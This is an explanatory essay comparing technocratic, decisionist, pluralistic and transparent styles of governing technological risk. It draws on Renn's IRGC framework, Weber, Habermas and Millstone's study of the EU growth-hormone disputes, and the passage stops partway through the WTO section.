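# Technocratic, decisionist, pluralistic and transparent styles of governing technological risk

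## Two kinds of disagreement and four ways to decide about a risk

Risk governance is how societies decide about activities that may cause harm, such as treating cattle with growth hormones, burying nuclear waste or releasing a new AI model. Scientists, officials, companies and the public all take part, and writers on the subject distinguish styles of decision by how large a role each group has. In a technocratic style, experts decide on scientific grounds. In a decisionist style, experts estimate the harm and accountable officials then decide what to do about it. In a pluralistic style, affected groups and citizens take part in the decision itself. In a transparent style, officials openly state the value-laden assumptions behind the assessment before the scientists start work.

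Which style suits a case depends partly on what people disagree about. *White Paper on Risk Governance* (Renn, 2008) gives two contrasting examples. Ortwin Renn, a German sociologist, wrote it for the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), which advises on risks that cross borders and first published the paper in 2005. In the first example, bicycle helmets, Renn considers the statistics straightforward. Some countries still leave the choice to the cyclist while others are more paternalistic, because they weigh personal freedom against safety differently, and better statistics would not resolve that disagreement. In the second, climate change as it stood in 2005, both the evidence and the values were in dispute. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific body on the subject, had worked hard to agree a common description of the risks and their uncertainties, but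 governments still had to choose their priorities, which a shared description could not determine.

### Risk, and what people can dispute about it

Renn defines a risk as an uncertain consequence of an event or activity for something that humans value. Its two components are how likely the consequence is and how severe it would be. A hazard is a source of potential harm. A sealed drum of poison is a hazard, but it poses a risk only if someone might come into contact with the contents.

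Because risk is defined partly by what humans value, any list of risks reflects those values. Societies select the risks they think worth watching from an endless number of possible bad outcomes, and different groups select different ones. Renn calls this selection "framing". In his example, consumers may regard every artificial food additive as a risk, while manufacturers worry more about the germs that grow when people store food badly at home.

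Risk assessment means estimating what harm a technology may do, how severe it would be and how likely it is. Assessors identify the hazard, determine who or what might be exposed to it and how vulnerable they are, and combine the two into an estimate, ideally a probability distribution over the possible consequences. They can draw the probabilities from accident records, component failure rates, epidemiological studies, experiments, expert judgement or scenarios. Renn points out that all these methods rely on the past performance of the same or a similar source of risk, or on an experiment. If circumstances change unforeseeably, some uncertainty remains.

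Risk management means choosing, carrying out and monitoring measures to deal with a risk. It is broader than risk assessment. Managers can substitute another technology, move the activity elsewhere, protect the people exposed or question the need that the technology serves, and they may act before any assessment exists. They also have to judge how much risk to allow. A tolerable risk is worth running for some benefit, provided that somebody works to reduce it. An acceptable risk is so low that it needs no further reduction. Renn considers drawing these lines one of the hardest tasks in the field.

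In Renn's view, the difficulties that assessors meet concern the state of knowledge about a hazard more than the hazard itself. Complexity means that the causal links between a source of risk and its effects are hard to trace and measure. Several chemicals may interact, an illness may appear decades after the exposure, or people may react differently. Technical uncertainty, which Renn simply calls uncertainty, is missing or disputed knowledge about how likely or how severe a harm is. Some of it comes from differences in vulnerability and from modelling errors, for instance when toxicologists extrapolate from animals to humans, and research can reduce that part. The rest comes from random events, the limits of any model and ignorance, and Renn regards it as irreducible. The place of ignorance in this scheme is questionable, because research does sometimes remove ignorance and Renn separates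 it from uncertainty in the same paper's glossary.

Ambiguity arises when people accept the results of an assessment but draw different conclusions from them. Renn (2012), in *Stakeholder and Public Involvement in Environmental Policy Making*, distinguishes two kinds. Interpretative ambiguity means that the same result supports different legitimate readings. Electromagnetic fields may intensify the activity of neurons, for example, and scientists who agree on the measurement can disagree about whether it shows damage or an ordinary bodily response. Value conflict, which Renn calls normative ambiguity, is disagreement about what a society should protect and how much risk it should tolerate. It can persist even when everybody agrees on the facts, as with the helmets. Renn's other examples include nuclear power, passive smoking and prenatal genetic screening.

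Renn treats interpretative ambiguity as a disagreement about evidence, and would leave it to the experts where people share the same values. The neuron example suggests that this classification is too simple. Whether a change in the body is a harm depends on someone's idea of harm, and Renn himself lists "the social definition of what is to be regarded as adverse" among the conventions that assessors need before they can begin. Such conventions are framing assumptions, which are choices made before an assessment about which harms, evidence and standards of proof count. The four styles differ in large part over who should make these choices.

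### The four styles compared

| Style | Who frames the problem | Who judges the evidence | Who sets the tolerable level of risk | What makes the decision legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technocratic | Experts, usually without saying so | Experts | Experts, on scientific grounds | The quality of the expertise |
| Decisionist | Officials choose the policy goal; experts frame the assessment | Experts | Accountable officials, once they have the assessment | Independent science, followed by a decision for which officials must answer |
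| Pluralistic | Affected groups and citizens, together with officials and experts | Experts above all, drawing also on what other participants know | The participants, by deliberation that feeds into the official decision | Fair access and fair treatment of every argument |
| Transparent | Accountable officials, openly and in advance | Experts, within the stated frame | Accountable officials, once they have the assessment | Officials answer for the framing as well as for the outcome |

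The four styles are ideal types, and real institutions mix them. A food agency, for example, may consult the public about labelling but leave toxicology to a closed committee.

### Weber, the technocrats and Habermas

The modern debate about experts and rulers starts with the German sociologist Max Weber, whose position Fischer (2008) reconstructs in *European governance still technocratic*. Weber recognised the rationality of professional administration but wanted a strict line between experts and political leaders. Because political goals conflict and facts alone cannot rank them, he thought politicians should set the values and scientists should supply knowledge as free of values as they can make it. Politicians could then accept or reject the scientists' advice. This arrangement is attractive because it makes clear who is responsible when a decision goes wrong.

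The technocratic reply came in the mid-twentieth century, chiefly from the sociologists Helmut Schelsky and Jacques Ellul, although Fischer finds forerunners in the early positivists Henri de Saint-Simon and Auguste Comte. Knowledge and technology were growing faster than politicians could follow. In Schelsky's view, politicians would come to depend wholly on experts, who could identify the "one best way" to solve a problem, and would eventually do little more than approve the experts' choice. The argument is stronger than its critics tend to allow. If a question about a chemical plant or a new drug has a right answer, a vote among people who cannot follow the evidence is a poor way to find it. Fischer also cites scholars who credit the European Union's expert committees with deciding efficiently and effectively. The European Commission relied heavily on these committees, and its president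 Jacques Santer claimed in 1997 that it "never ignored any of the scientific recommendations".

The two strongest objections to technocracy concern values and expert disagreement. First, political decisions always involve judgements about what is good or fair, and a politician who presents such a decision as a technical necessity only hides the judgement. Second, scientists seldom all agree, so a government can usually find an expert who takes the opposite view, and each side then insists that its own experts are the best.

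In the 1960s, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas compared the two positions and accepted neither. He objected to Weber's separation because scientists also have interests and values. In his alternative, the pragmatic model, experts and politicians continually criticize and communicate with each other, and the public takes part. Habermas considered it the only one of the three models that needs a democracy, since a dictator can both employ scientists and overrule them.

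### Bringing the public in

Later writers gave the public a much larger role. In the reflexive model that Fischer associates with the sociologist Ulrich Beck, citizens and non-governmental organisations become the key actors, offering perspectives that scientists lack and helping to supervise the expert committees. The argument for this model is that modern problems create the situations for which Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz coined the term "post-normal science", where "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent". In such situations the experts disagree and politicians recruit them as allies, so neither the technocrat's firm answer nor Weber's clean division is available.

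Renn proposes a milder approach, which he calls inclusive governance. Political, business, scientific and civil-society actors jointly frame the problem, generate and evaluate options, and reach a conclusion. All groups have the same right to raise a concern. For example, if people accept higher risks when they are in control, economists may not dismiss that preference because it makes safety spending inefficient. But Renn argues that judging how far an activity really threatens what people care about is primarily a task for those with the knowledge and skill to measure it. He also does not treat the participants' agreement as the final decision on a regulation, although he asks for a clear link between the participatory body and the authorities that carry decisions out.

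Renn cites evidence that participants in well-run processes come to trust one another, particularly in local disputes, where people know each other and the issue is close at hand. He expects trust and consensus to be much harder to reach on global issues. He also writes that inclusive procedures produce better outcomes than conventional ones, from effectiveness to public acceptance, but he presents this as the council's conviction rather than a measured result.

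Agreement becomes harder to reach as more groups take part, because each brings interests that the agreement has to accommodate. Renn concedes that some actors may even benefit if the talks collapse. Fischer cites sceptics who fear that experts will lose credibility once campaigners sit on their committees, and who doubt that laypeople can add much to a scientific discussion. Renn's division of labour partly addresses these objections, since laypeople contribute their concerns and values, along with any first-hand knowledge they have. But it helps little when people disagree about whether an effect counts as harm at all.

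### The three models of 2004

Erik Millstone and four colleagues took up that last problem in *Science in Trade Disputes Related to Potential Risks* (2004), a study for the European Commission's Institute for Prospective Technological Studies. They interviewed officials and advisers about food and farming disputes between Europe and the United States, and found that most of them described policy-making in either technocratic or decisionist terms. The researchers thought both descriptions were inadequate and added the transparent model as a third.

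Their decisionism differs from Weber's in its order. Weber's politicians set the goals and then call on experts to serve them. In the version that Millstone and colleagues heard from officials, experts first complete a risk assessment free of politics, and officials then weigh the result against economic, social and ethical considerations. Americans know this as the "Red Book" model, after the nickname of a 1983 report by the US National Research Council. Both versions leave questions of fact to experts and questions of value to policymakers. By 2004, the second version was the orthodoxy in every jurisdiction the team examined.

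The decisionist model explains how two countries with the same evidence can both be rational and still reach different decisions, because they tolerate different levels of risk. It does not explain well why their scientific committees so often disagree too. A decisionist has to suspect that one of the committees did shoddy or biased work. Millstone and colleagues argue instead that the committees were answering different questions. Somebody had decided, often without noticing, which effects to assess, which evidence to admit, how to treat the gaps and how much proof was enough.

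The Codex Alimentarius Commission, the joint body of two UN agencies that sets baseline standards for traded food, calls such choices "risk assessment policy" when officials make them deliberately. A 2003 Codex text says risk managers should set this policy before the assessment, in consultation with the assessors and all other interested parties. This is the core of the transparent style, in which officials apply values both when they frame the assessment and when they judge its result, and answer for both.

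The label "transparent" is easily misread. Publishing minutes and data does not make a process transparent in this sense if its framing assumptions remain implicit in how the experts usually work. Millstone and colleagues meant that observers would see existing practice working as the model describes if it were open, not that it was open.

The technocratic, decisionist and transparent models differ most clearly over precaution, the policy of acting against a possible harm before the proof is complete. A technocrat who believes the science is sufficient sees no need for precaution. A decisionist allows it after the assessment, when officials must decide how cautious to be about the remaining uncertainty, and holds that the assessment itself can be neither cautious nor bold. On the transparent view, an assessment can be cautious or bold, because someone had to choose how much evidence of safety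 to demand.

One worry is that officials who may instruct scientists in advance will steer them. Millstone and colleagues report that during the British crisis over mad cow disease, the most senior civil servant at the Ministry of Agriculture told the chairman of an expert committee that the scientists should give no advice that would raise public spending. The committee resisted, at least to some extent. That instruction was also a risk manager's framing of the scientists' work, but the transparent style would not allow it, because it restricted what the experts could conclude and the public did not hear of it at the time. Under the transparent style, officials may name the risks they want examined but may not prescribe the findings. This distinction is sound but limited, because an official who leaves an awkward harm out of the scope can shape the result almost as surely as one who dictates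 it. One safeguard, suggested by a remark of Millstone and colleagues, is for officials to set only the minimum scope, so that assessors remain free to add to it.

### Where the four names come from

Renn's framework is the best-known attempt to match the process to the kind of disagreement, but his White Paper does not support crediting the four styles to him as a set. The technocratic, decisionist and transparent models appear together in the JRC-IPTS study, whose terms for the first two go back to the older German debate. The study has no "pluralistic" model. The content of that style is closest to Renn's inclusive governance, a label he kept in later work such as Renn and Schweizer (2008), in *Inclusive Risk Governance*. Renn and Klinke (2014), in *Risk governance*, also describe many actors who bring different knowledge claims, values and interests to decisions about risk, but describing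 that plurality is not the same as naming a style after it. Whether Renn ever used the four names together is unconfirmed, so it is safer to credit each style to its own source.

Fischer treats the third models of Habermas and Millstone as nearly the same idea. Both reject a clean separation of facts from values, but Beck wants citizens to supervise the experts, while Millstone has officials brief the experts. Treating the pluralistic and transparent styles as separate preserves that difference. The Codex text shows that a government can still combine them, by consulting the public on the framing and then taking responsibility for it.

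Renn's White Paper lists four policy-making styles, drawn from earlier work by policy analysts. In the adversarial style, rival groups compete in an open forum, and officials insist on formal scientific proof because opponents can challenge their decisions. In the fiduciary style, a closed circle of patrons decides on behalf of the common good, and the public may submit arguments but cannot take part in the negotiations. In the consensual style, a group of influential people settle their conflicts privately before any formal meeting. The corporatist style is similar but has stricter rules. It brings selected experts together with representatives of employers, unions, churches, environmentalists and other major interests, who bargain within limits set by the science.

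These four describe a country's political culture, meaning who has access to power and how openly the participants fight. The technocratic, decisionist, pluralistic and transparent styles describe where expertise and values enter a decision. The same political culture can therefore go with different styles. For example, a fiduciary ministry can be technocratic and adopt whatever its advisers conclude, or decisionist and overrule them after hearing them out.

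Other authors classify styles of governance differently, sometimes using the same terms. Landeweerd and Van Hoyweghen identify technocratic, applied-ethics and public-participation styles in European science policy. The public-participation style resembles the pluralistic style, but applied ethics has no counterpart among the four. In *Risk Communication and Management in the Twenty-First Century*, Löfstedt (2004) contrasts an old "consensual" model of European regulation, which he dates as far back as 1842, with a new "participatory-transparent" one. He combines participation and transparency in one model, whereas the four styles assign them to different people.

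## How Renn's framework matches the process to the disagreement

Renn designed the IRGC framework so that the type of difficulty a risk presents determines who discusses it and how. Experts are needed when it is hard to trace how several chemicals interact, and the public should also take part when values conflict, as with bicycle helmets. The framework has four phases, with communication throughout: pre-assessment, appraisal, characterisation and evaluation, and management. The phases have a logical order, but Renn expects people to go back and forth between them.

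### The four phases

In pre-assessment, the participants decide what the problem is. They choose which harms to examine, look for early warnings, decide how thorough the assessment needs to be and settle its scientific conventions. In a later chapter, *Governance Requirements for Complex Risks*, Renn asks whether analysts of genetically modified organisms should look only at health and the environment, or also at economic concentration and dependence on large suppliers. The scientific conventions matter as much as the choice of harms. They include how to combine early deaths, late deaths and chronic illness on one scale, and which curve to use to infer the effect of a low dose from high-dose experiments. Renn considers such conventions unavoidable and does not think they discredit the results, but he wants risk managers and interested parties to know them and understand the reasons for them.

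Appraisal consists of the scientific risk assessment and a concern assessment, in which social scientists and economists use surveys, focus groups, economic models and structured hearings to find out what people associate with the risk. A passenger may know that flying is statistically safer than driving and still be more afraid on a plane, because a plane crash seems to offer no escape. Researchers also estimate the indirect consequences of such fears, including liability claims, insurance costs and lost confidence in institutions, which can extend far beyond the direct damage.

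Concern assessment studies the public's worries but does not give the public a part in the decision, however thorough the research is. Renn wants stakeholders, meaning organised groups affected by the risk or its management, to join the appraisal only where their knowledge would improve it.

In the third phase, scientists first characterise the risk by summarising the estimates, the remaining uncertainties and the possible outcomes, and they suggest ways of dealing with them. The participants then evaluate the risk in light of their values, asking whether society needs the technology, whether a substitute exists and whether the benefits justify the risk. Renn insists on distinguishing these two tasks but does not require separate organisations for them. American regulators tend to combine them, while European regulators tend to keep them apart, particularly for food, and he sees good reasons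 for both arrangements.

Risk managers first list the options, such as technical limits, taxes, compulsory insurance, labels or a ban. They compare these by criteria such as effectiveness, cost, side effects, fairness and public acceptance, then choose, implement their choice and monitor the results. Ideally, experts supply the evidence on how each option performs, and politically legitimate decision-makers determine how much each criterion counts.

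Renn argues that communication has to run in both directions, citing the risk scholar William Leiss's history of earlier attempts that failed. Professionals first tried to educate the public by comparing risks. They argued that anyone who accepted a certain number of deaths from one voluntary activity should accept another activity that killed fewer people, but audiences refused to ignore the differences in circumstances. The professionals then turned to public relations, which persuaded many people to give up unhealthy habits but failed to convince most of them that the authorities were handling technological risks properly. In the current approach, risk managers are supposed to learn from the public as well as inform it.

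### The traffic-light diagram

The evaluation phase ends with a judgement about whether a risk is acceptable, tolerable or intolerable. Renn illustrates this with a diagram that plots the severity of the consequences on the horizontal axis and their probability on the vertical axis. Risks in the green zone, near the origin, are acceptable. Those in the yellow or amber zone are tolerable but must be made as low as reasonably possible. Risks in the red zone, where severe consequences are likely, are intolerable.

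Evidence can show where a risk lies on the diagram, but Renn argues that it cannot determine where one zone ends and the next begins. Suppose assessors agree that a chemical plant will kill one neighbour every hundred years on average. Whether one death is too many depends on what the neighbours and the rest of society value, and the evidence shows only how far the plant violates those values.

The diagram also leaves out benefits, although a risk is tolerable only because of them. Two plants with the same expected death toll could reasonably belong in different zones if one makes a vital medicine and the other makes perfume. The position of a risk also partly reflects values, because putting deaths and illnesses on one axis requires deciding how much each counts. If the probability is unknown, assessors cannot place the risk at a single point.

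Authorities have drawn the lines in different ways. Britain's Health and Safety Executive developed a procedure for chemical risks that compares them with other risks. In Switzerland, Basel County convened a round table of industry, administrators, county officials, environmentalists and neighbourhood groups, with a professional mediator. According to *Governance Requirements for Complex Risks*, the participants struggled to reach a consensus and agreed on lines that would apply only for a limited time, on the understanding that the standards would tighten as better safety measures became available.

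The action is fairly clear for risks in the diagram's outer zones. Managers should replace an intolerable activity with another that offers similar benefits, after checking that the replacement is not worse. Where they cannot remove the source, as with earthquakes, they should reduce people's exposure and vulnerability. They can leave acceptable risks to private actors, who may buy insurance or take extra precautions voluntarily. Most risk management concerns the amber zone and the risks whose zone people dispute. Later versions of the diagram add light green and orange transition zones for disputed cases.

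For disputes among experts, Renn recommends an exceedance probability curve, which shows the probability P(L > x) that the actual loss L will exceed each level of loss x. His example concerns earthquake damage to homes in Seattle, with additional curves marking the 5% and 95% confidence limits. Drawing the curve puts pressure on experts to state their assumptions. The curve works well for damage measured in dollars, but it cannot resolve a dispute about whether an effect is a loss at all, such as the effect of electromagnetic fields on neurons.

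### The matching rule

Renn divides risks into four classes according to what makes them difficult and assigns a management strategy and a form of discussion to each.

| Class of risk | Management strategy | Form of discussion | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple: clear causes, little uncertainty, agreed values | Routine: apply the law, standards and cost-benefit analysis | Instrumental: find the most suitable measures | Agency staff, directly affected groups and enforcement personnel |
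| Complex: causal links that are hard to trace | Risk-informed: obtain the best evidence and make people or structures more robust | Epistemological: resolve disagreements about knowledge | Experts and others with relevant knowledge, from universities, government, industry or civil society |
| Uncertain: likelihood or severity poorly known | Precaution-based: proceed cautiously and prepare for surprises | Reflective: weigh too much protection against too little | Policymakers, scientists and the main stakeholder groups |
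| Ambiguous: contested interpretations or values | Discourse-based: look for common values or a fair way to decide | Participative: debate the values and the framing openly | All of these groups and the wider public, including people affected only indirectly |

A simple risk can still be a large one. Car accidents are a simple risk because their causes and consequences are well known and hardly anyone disputes that society should prevent them. Renn warns that risks often prove less simple than they first appear, so agencies should review them regularly.

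Oil platforms are a good example of a complex risk. Renn points out in *Inclusive Resilience* that their many interacting devices can fail in many combinations, but engineers can model most of the paths to a major accident in advance. He suggests resolving disagreements about such models with methods like the Delphi survey, in which experts give estimates, see the group's estimates and then revise their own. Managers can also add safety factors, normally 10 to 100 for workplace exposure and 100 to 1,000 for public exposure, or install a second safety device in case the first one fails.

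Discussion of an ambiguous risk has to start with what the problem is. In the debate about "designer babies", some people worry about the dangers of altering human genes, while others object to the aim of improving people's performance. A safety study might reassure the first group but would not address the second group's objection. Renn therefore recommends citizens' juries, consensus conferences and similar forums, where people can question the goal as well as the risk. Participants look for values they share and for options that let people live by their own idea of a good life without preventing others from doing so.

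### Small steps and reversibility

When a risk is uncertain, managers cannot calculate how much protection is worth paying for, so Renn advises them to use properties of the hazard instead. They may not know how likely a chemical is to cause illness, but they can find out how long it persists, how widely it spreads and whether anyone could remove it. A persistent and widespread chemical deserves more caution than one that breaks down quickly inside a sealed plant.

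Managers should then introduce the activity in small steps, contain it and monitor it closely, so that they can stop or reverse it if harm appears or new knowledge emerges. The main purpose is to avoid irreversible damage while people learn from limited mistakes. Society should also become more resilient, or better able to withstand surprises, by keeping several means to the same end and preparing for emergencies, even without a specific threat in view.

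This advice is sound where harm appears quickly and the activity can be reversed. It is less reliable for delayed effects. If an illness takes decades to develop, a small trial may look safe for years, and each successful step will encourage a larger one. Managers would need to know roughly how long to wait, but they often don't know this.

Caution can also harm people. *The International Risk Governance Council* (Morgan, Florin and colleagues, 2025) describes a conference that the council held in London in 2016, which discussed, among other topics, how safe self-driving cars should be before regulators allow them on the roads. The conference report argued that waiting for perfect cars would prolong the known dangers of human driving. It suggested introducing the cars when they were somewhat safer than human drivers, or arguably even slightly earlier, because experience on the road would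 improve them faster. This argument depends on early use improving the cars faster, and the people who bear the extra risk may not be those who benefit later.

Science cannot determine the right balance between too much protection, which may block a useful innovation, and too little, which may expose people to a catastrophe. Renn therefore wants policymakers, scientists and stakeholders to discuss how much uncertainty and ignorance they would accept in exchange for a given benefit. The settings he recommends include round tables, mediation and mixed advisory committees.

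### Who leads the judgement, and in which style

The people who take part in a discussion do not necessarily lead the judgement of tolerability. Renn advises letting the assessors dominate if a risk is highly complex but has little uncertainty and hardly any ambiguity. If major uncertainties remain and people interpret the results in very different ways, he advises risk managers to take the lead. He does not say directly who should lead when a risk is very uncertain but its interpretation is undisputed, though his advice that managers bring stakeholders into the evaluation suggests that managers should.

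This rule is in some tension with Renn's view that experts should resolve interpretative ambiguity when everyone shares the same values. One way to reconcile them is to leave narrow scientific disputes about an established result to the assessors and give managers the lead when the dispute is about what the result means for society. The example of electromagnetic fields shows that this boundary is hard to find in practice.

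Renn does not connect these rules to the technocratic, decisionist, pluralistic and transparent styles, so any mapping between them is an interpretation. His treatment of simple risks is closer to Weber's version of decisionism than to technocracy. Agency staff apply routine methods with little debate, but legislators have already set the goal and the staff only look for the best means. The assessors' leading role for complex risks is the most technocratic part of the framework. Even there, Renn relies on experts only because the values are not in dispute, whereas a technocrat would rely on them because they know best. The oil platform example shows how narrow this condition is. Renn says that once the engineers have modelled the accidents, the major challenge is to determine how much one is willing to invest in resilience, which is not an engineering question.

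Renn's approach to uncertain risks combines the decisionist and pluralistic styles. Managers take charge after the scientific assessment, as in the decisionist style, but stakeholders help decide how large the safety margin should be. His approach to ambiguous risks is the most pluralistic, since the public can challenge the framing as well as the conclusions.

The transparent style has no class of its own in this scheme. It fits best in pre-assessment, the first stage. Renn borrows the Codex term "risk assessment policy" for the part of that stage that covers screening risks and choosing how to assess them. He wants the scientific conventions explained to everyone concerned, but he allows scientists to set them alone or together with risk managers. Under the transparent style, accountable officials must set the conventions and answer for them. An agency could therefore follow Renn's framework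 closely without being transparent in this sense.

### Who decides what kind of risk it is

The matching rule works only if somebody first classifies the risk, and people may dispute the classification too, because it affects their influence. A manufacturer may prefer to call a risk complex so that experts dominate the discussion, while its opponents may call it ambiguous to open the discussion to the public. Renn recognises that some people have an interest in creating alarm and others in concealing or playing down a risk.

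Renn's solution is a screening board that classifies risks before the assessment begins. Its members would be risk and concern assessors, risk managers and important stakeholders, such as industry, non-governmental organisations and related government agencies. He calls their deliberation a "design discourse". They would also set priorities, choose the assessment policy and plan who should take part later. They could change the classification as new information came in.

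If the members cannot agree, Renn suggests a detailed worst-case analysis of how well society could monitor the risk. The board would ask whether people could detect harm in time and remove its source, and whether the surveillance was strong enough. In effect, this treats a risk whose class is disputed as an uncertain one, which is a reasonable default because it keeps options open. However, it favours people whose main concern is safety, because a plan to monitor a technology does little for someone who objects to its purpose.

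The board makes the dispute more manageable but does not remove it. Renn does not specify who appoints the members, and whoever does can influence the classification. The board also has to judge how ambiguous a risk is before the concern assessment has shown what the public thinks. If it wrongly classifies a risk as simple, the agency will consult few of the people who could point out the mistake. Being allowed to reclassify the risk helps only if somebody keeps looking for dissent.

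Renn's examples show how uncertain classification can be. In the White Paper, he uses smoking to illustrate value conflict, because everyone knows the dangers but countries disagree about whether to tolerate them. In *Governance Requirements for Complex Risks*, the known health risks of smoking illustrate a simple problem. Both descriptions make sense, since the first is about what governments should do and the second is about what smoking does to the body. A board would have to decide which question it was classifying. The same chapter rates nuclear energy as high in complexity and ambiguity but relatively low in uncertainty. An opponent who distrusts the accident estimates would surely dispute the uncertainty rating.

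### Is the matching too rigid?

The Dutch risk scholar Marjolein van Asselt criticised the scheme in 2005 for linking each characteristic of a risk too rigidly to one form of discussion. Renn concedes that his scheme is extremely simplified. He replies that it describes ideal cases and offers general orientation, not a strict recipe.

This reply is fair but incomplete. The scheme can still help an agency avoid ordering another toxicology study to settle a moral dispute, or asking a citizens' jury to estimate a dose-response curve. But Renn and Klinke also write that most risks combine complexity, uncertainty and ambiguity. If so, risks with only one of these features are rare, and officials need to know how to combine the strategies more than how each works alone.

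Renn and Klinke partly answer this question. They recommend a participative process when ambiguity is high, whether uncertainty is low or high, and Renn later explicitly extends this to complexity. Ambiguity therefore determines who takes part, while the measures can depend on the risk's other characteristics, so precautionary measures remain available. In applying the framework to urban planning, Renn and Klinke recommend the best technical knowledge where complexity is high, reversible and robust measures where uncertainty is high, and participation where ambiguity is high, so a risk with all three characteristics would call for all three responses.

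Combining the strategies can still cause conflict. One of their examples is the smart city, where people may worry about network failures and privacy but also object to a system designed to steer their choices. A city could deal with the uncertainty by testing the system in one district and switching it off if something went wrong. But residents who object to being steered would see even a reversible trial as the start of what they oppose. For them, the public discussion would have to come before the trial, and the framework has no general rule about that order.

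Participation does not guarantee agreement either, so Renn and Klinke give discourse-based management two possible goals. The participants may reach a common understanding or, failing that, find a procedure for making a binding decision that all sides regard as legitimate. The second goal is more realistic for deep value conflicts, since people who will never agree about a technology may still accept a fair vote or a parliamentary decision.

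### Revisions and tests

In 2012, Andreas Klinke, a political scientist, and Renn revised the framework in response to comments on the original. They renamed the early phases, relabelled simple risks as "linear", and made characterisation and evaluation separate steps. They also emphasised continuous learning and the resources that institutions need, such as money, databases, skilled staff and networks of trust. They largely kept the matching of risks to forms of discussion, so the revision addressed institutions' capacity more than it addressed van Asselt's objection.

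Researchers have tested the framework in short case studies of genetically modified organisms, stem cells, nature-based tourism and Europe's gas infrastructure. According to *Governance Requirements for Complex Risks*, they wanted to know whether it helped users cover all the relevant issues and develop suitable strategies, and the results contributed to several revisions. The studies are useful tests of whether the framework is complete and practical, but they are weaker evidence that it leads to better decisions, which would require comparing them with similar cases handled another way. They also appeared in a volume that Renn co-edited.

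The same chapter uses four cases to show how much can depend on factors outside the core framework. Authorities can manage listeria in cheese made from unpasteurised milk entirely within the framework's phases. For Russian gas pipelines, institutions need further skills and strategies to deal with political dependence and possible terrorist attacks. Acrylamide, a carcinogen found in fried potatoes and crispbread, required long negotiations among regulators, producers, campaigners and scientists. With genetically modified organisms, a country's social and political culture shapes the whole debate. The framework may therefore help a government identify the right participants without giving it the capacity or political support to act on their conclusions.

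Morgan and colleagues published their history of the council in *Risk Analysis* after the council had closed. The IRGC began as an independent Swiss foundation in 2003, moved to the technical university EPFL in Lausanne in 2012 and operated there until 2023. Its international character and its dual role as an academic institution and a think tank had made it difficult to find further funding. The history is an insider account, since its authors include Renn, the council's former managing director and the former chair of its scientific council. They write that the framework provided the conceptual foundation for much of the council's work, and that a 2017 summary version included some practical experience from risk governance agencies.

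Some of the council's projects resemble the forms of discussion in the framework, although the history does not present them as tests of the matching rule. In 2013, the council helped bring together reactor vendors, utilities, regulators and researchers to consider whether small nuclear reactors would make it easier to divert fuel for weapons. The participants alternated between presentations and detailed workbooks in which they recorded their judgements of six designs, much as experts would in an epistemological discussion. For synthetic biology, which was changing quickly, the council recommended establishing baselines, collecting new information and agreeing on procedures for changing the initial policies.

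The council's most controversial topic was solar radiation management, cooling the planet by reflecting more sunlight back into space. A report prepared in 2010 argued for research into the technique so that governments could make an informed response if a country used it alone or if a climate emergency occurred. The board was not comfortable issuing the report as an official product, so the council published it under its authors' names, and later did the same with a few other controversial subjects.

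## Growth hormones in European farming: expert verdicts and an explicit question

Farmers can use hormones to make beef cattle gain weight faster or dairy cows give more milk. The United States allows both uses and the European Union forbids both. European experts repeatedly judged the beef hormones acceptably safe, but European ministers banned them, and the European Community, the Union's forerunner, lost the resulting case at the World Trade Organization (WTO). For the milk hormone, recombinant bovine somatotropin (rBST), the European Commission asked its scientists an unusually wide set of questions, and one of their 1999 reports gave the Commission grounds for a ban that the United States did not challenge. The beef dispute shows difficulties with the technocratic style, and the rBST case is a partial example of the transparent style.

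### How Millstone's team compared the disputes

Both cases come from the JRC-IPTS study that introduced the transparent model. The study also covered a third dispute, over genetically modified maize. Millstone and colleagues examined how Austria, France, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Community handled each product, and how the WTO dealt with the conflicts between them. They first collected documents on what was decided and how, then interviewed officials who ran the regulatory systems and scientists who sat on official advisory committees. They also spoke to outside scientists, companies, and consumer and environmental groups, mainly to compare their accounts with the official ones.

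This combination is useful because the documents show which questions a committee received, while the interviews show how the people involved understood the disagreement. However, the researchers chose interviewees by their institutional position and could not establish how representative they were. Because all three cases were disputes, they can show that differences in framing sustain some disagreements, but not how often committees with different questions reach the same conclusion without anyone noticing.

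### A ban against the experts' advice

The beef dispute concerned six hormones. Oestradiol-17β, progesterone and testosterone occur naturally, while trenbolone acetate, zeranol and melengestrol acetate (MGA) are synthetic. The legal history appears in *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998), a ruling by the WTO's Appellate Body. In 1981, the Community introduced a general ban on hormones in farm animals, but it let member states continue allowing all of the six except MGA for growth promotion until it had examined their effects in detail.

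The Lamming Committee, which advised the Community, judged the use of the hormones acceptably safe in 1982, as did the Community's scientific committees for animal nutrition later that year and for food in 1984. A joint expert committee of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and World Health Organization agreed, as did a Community scientific conference in 1995. American regulators also had no objection.

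The Council of Ministers, which represents the member states' governments, nevertheless extended the ban to the other five hormones in a directive of December 1985. The European Court of Justice annulled the directive on procedural grounds in February 1988, and the Council adopted one identical in substance within two weeks. The ban applied to European farmers as well as to imported meat, although veterinarians could still use the natural hormones to treat animals.

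Millstone and colleagues point out that the reviewers were supposed to judge only the science, but "acceptably safe" is also a judgement about how much risk people should bear. Ministers could therefore reject the verdict without disputing the toxicology, although a technocrat would expect so many favourable reviews to settle the matter.

The ministers' procedure also had a weakness. Under the decisionist model, ministers may reject a product that experts consider safe, but they are supposed to start from the experts' assessment. The countries least willing to accept the hormones had done the least formal assessment before the ban, whereas Britain, which favoured them, had done some. The preambles to the directives mentioned none of the studies that the Community later cited in its defence.

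The officials and advisers the researchers interviewed often thought that only the other side had let politics influence its position. One member of a British expert committee said that the United States, Britain and some other European countries had taken a purely scientific view of beef hormones, while economic, political and consumer considerations had intruded into the European position. But he replied "you must be joking" when the interviewer asked whether American policy was really free of politics and economics.

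### What the WTO did and did not decide

The WTO's Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures, negotiated with the hormone dispute in mind, came into force in 1995 and gave the United States a new way to challenge the ban. The agreement encourages governments to adopt international standards, which for food are those of the Codex Alimentarius Commission. A government may set stricter rules, but it must base them on a risk assessment. If the scientific evidence is insufficient, it may act provisionally while it looks for more.

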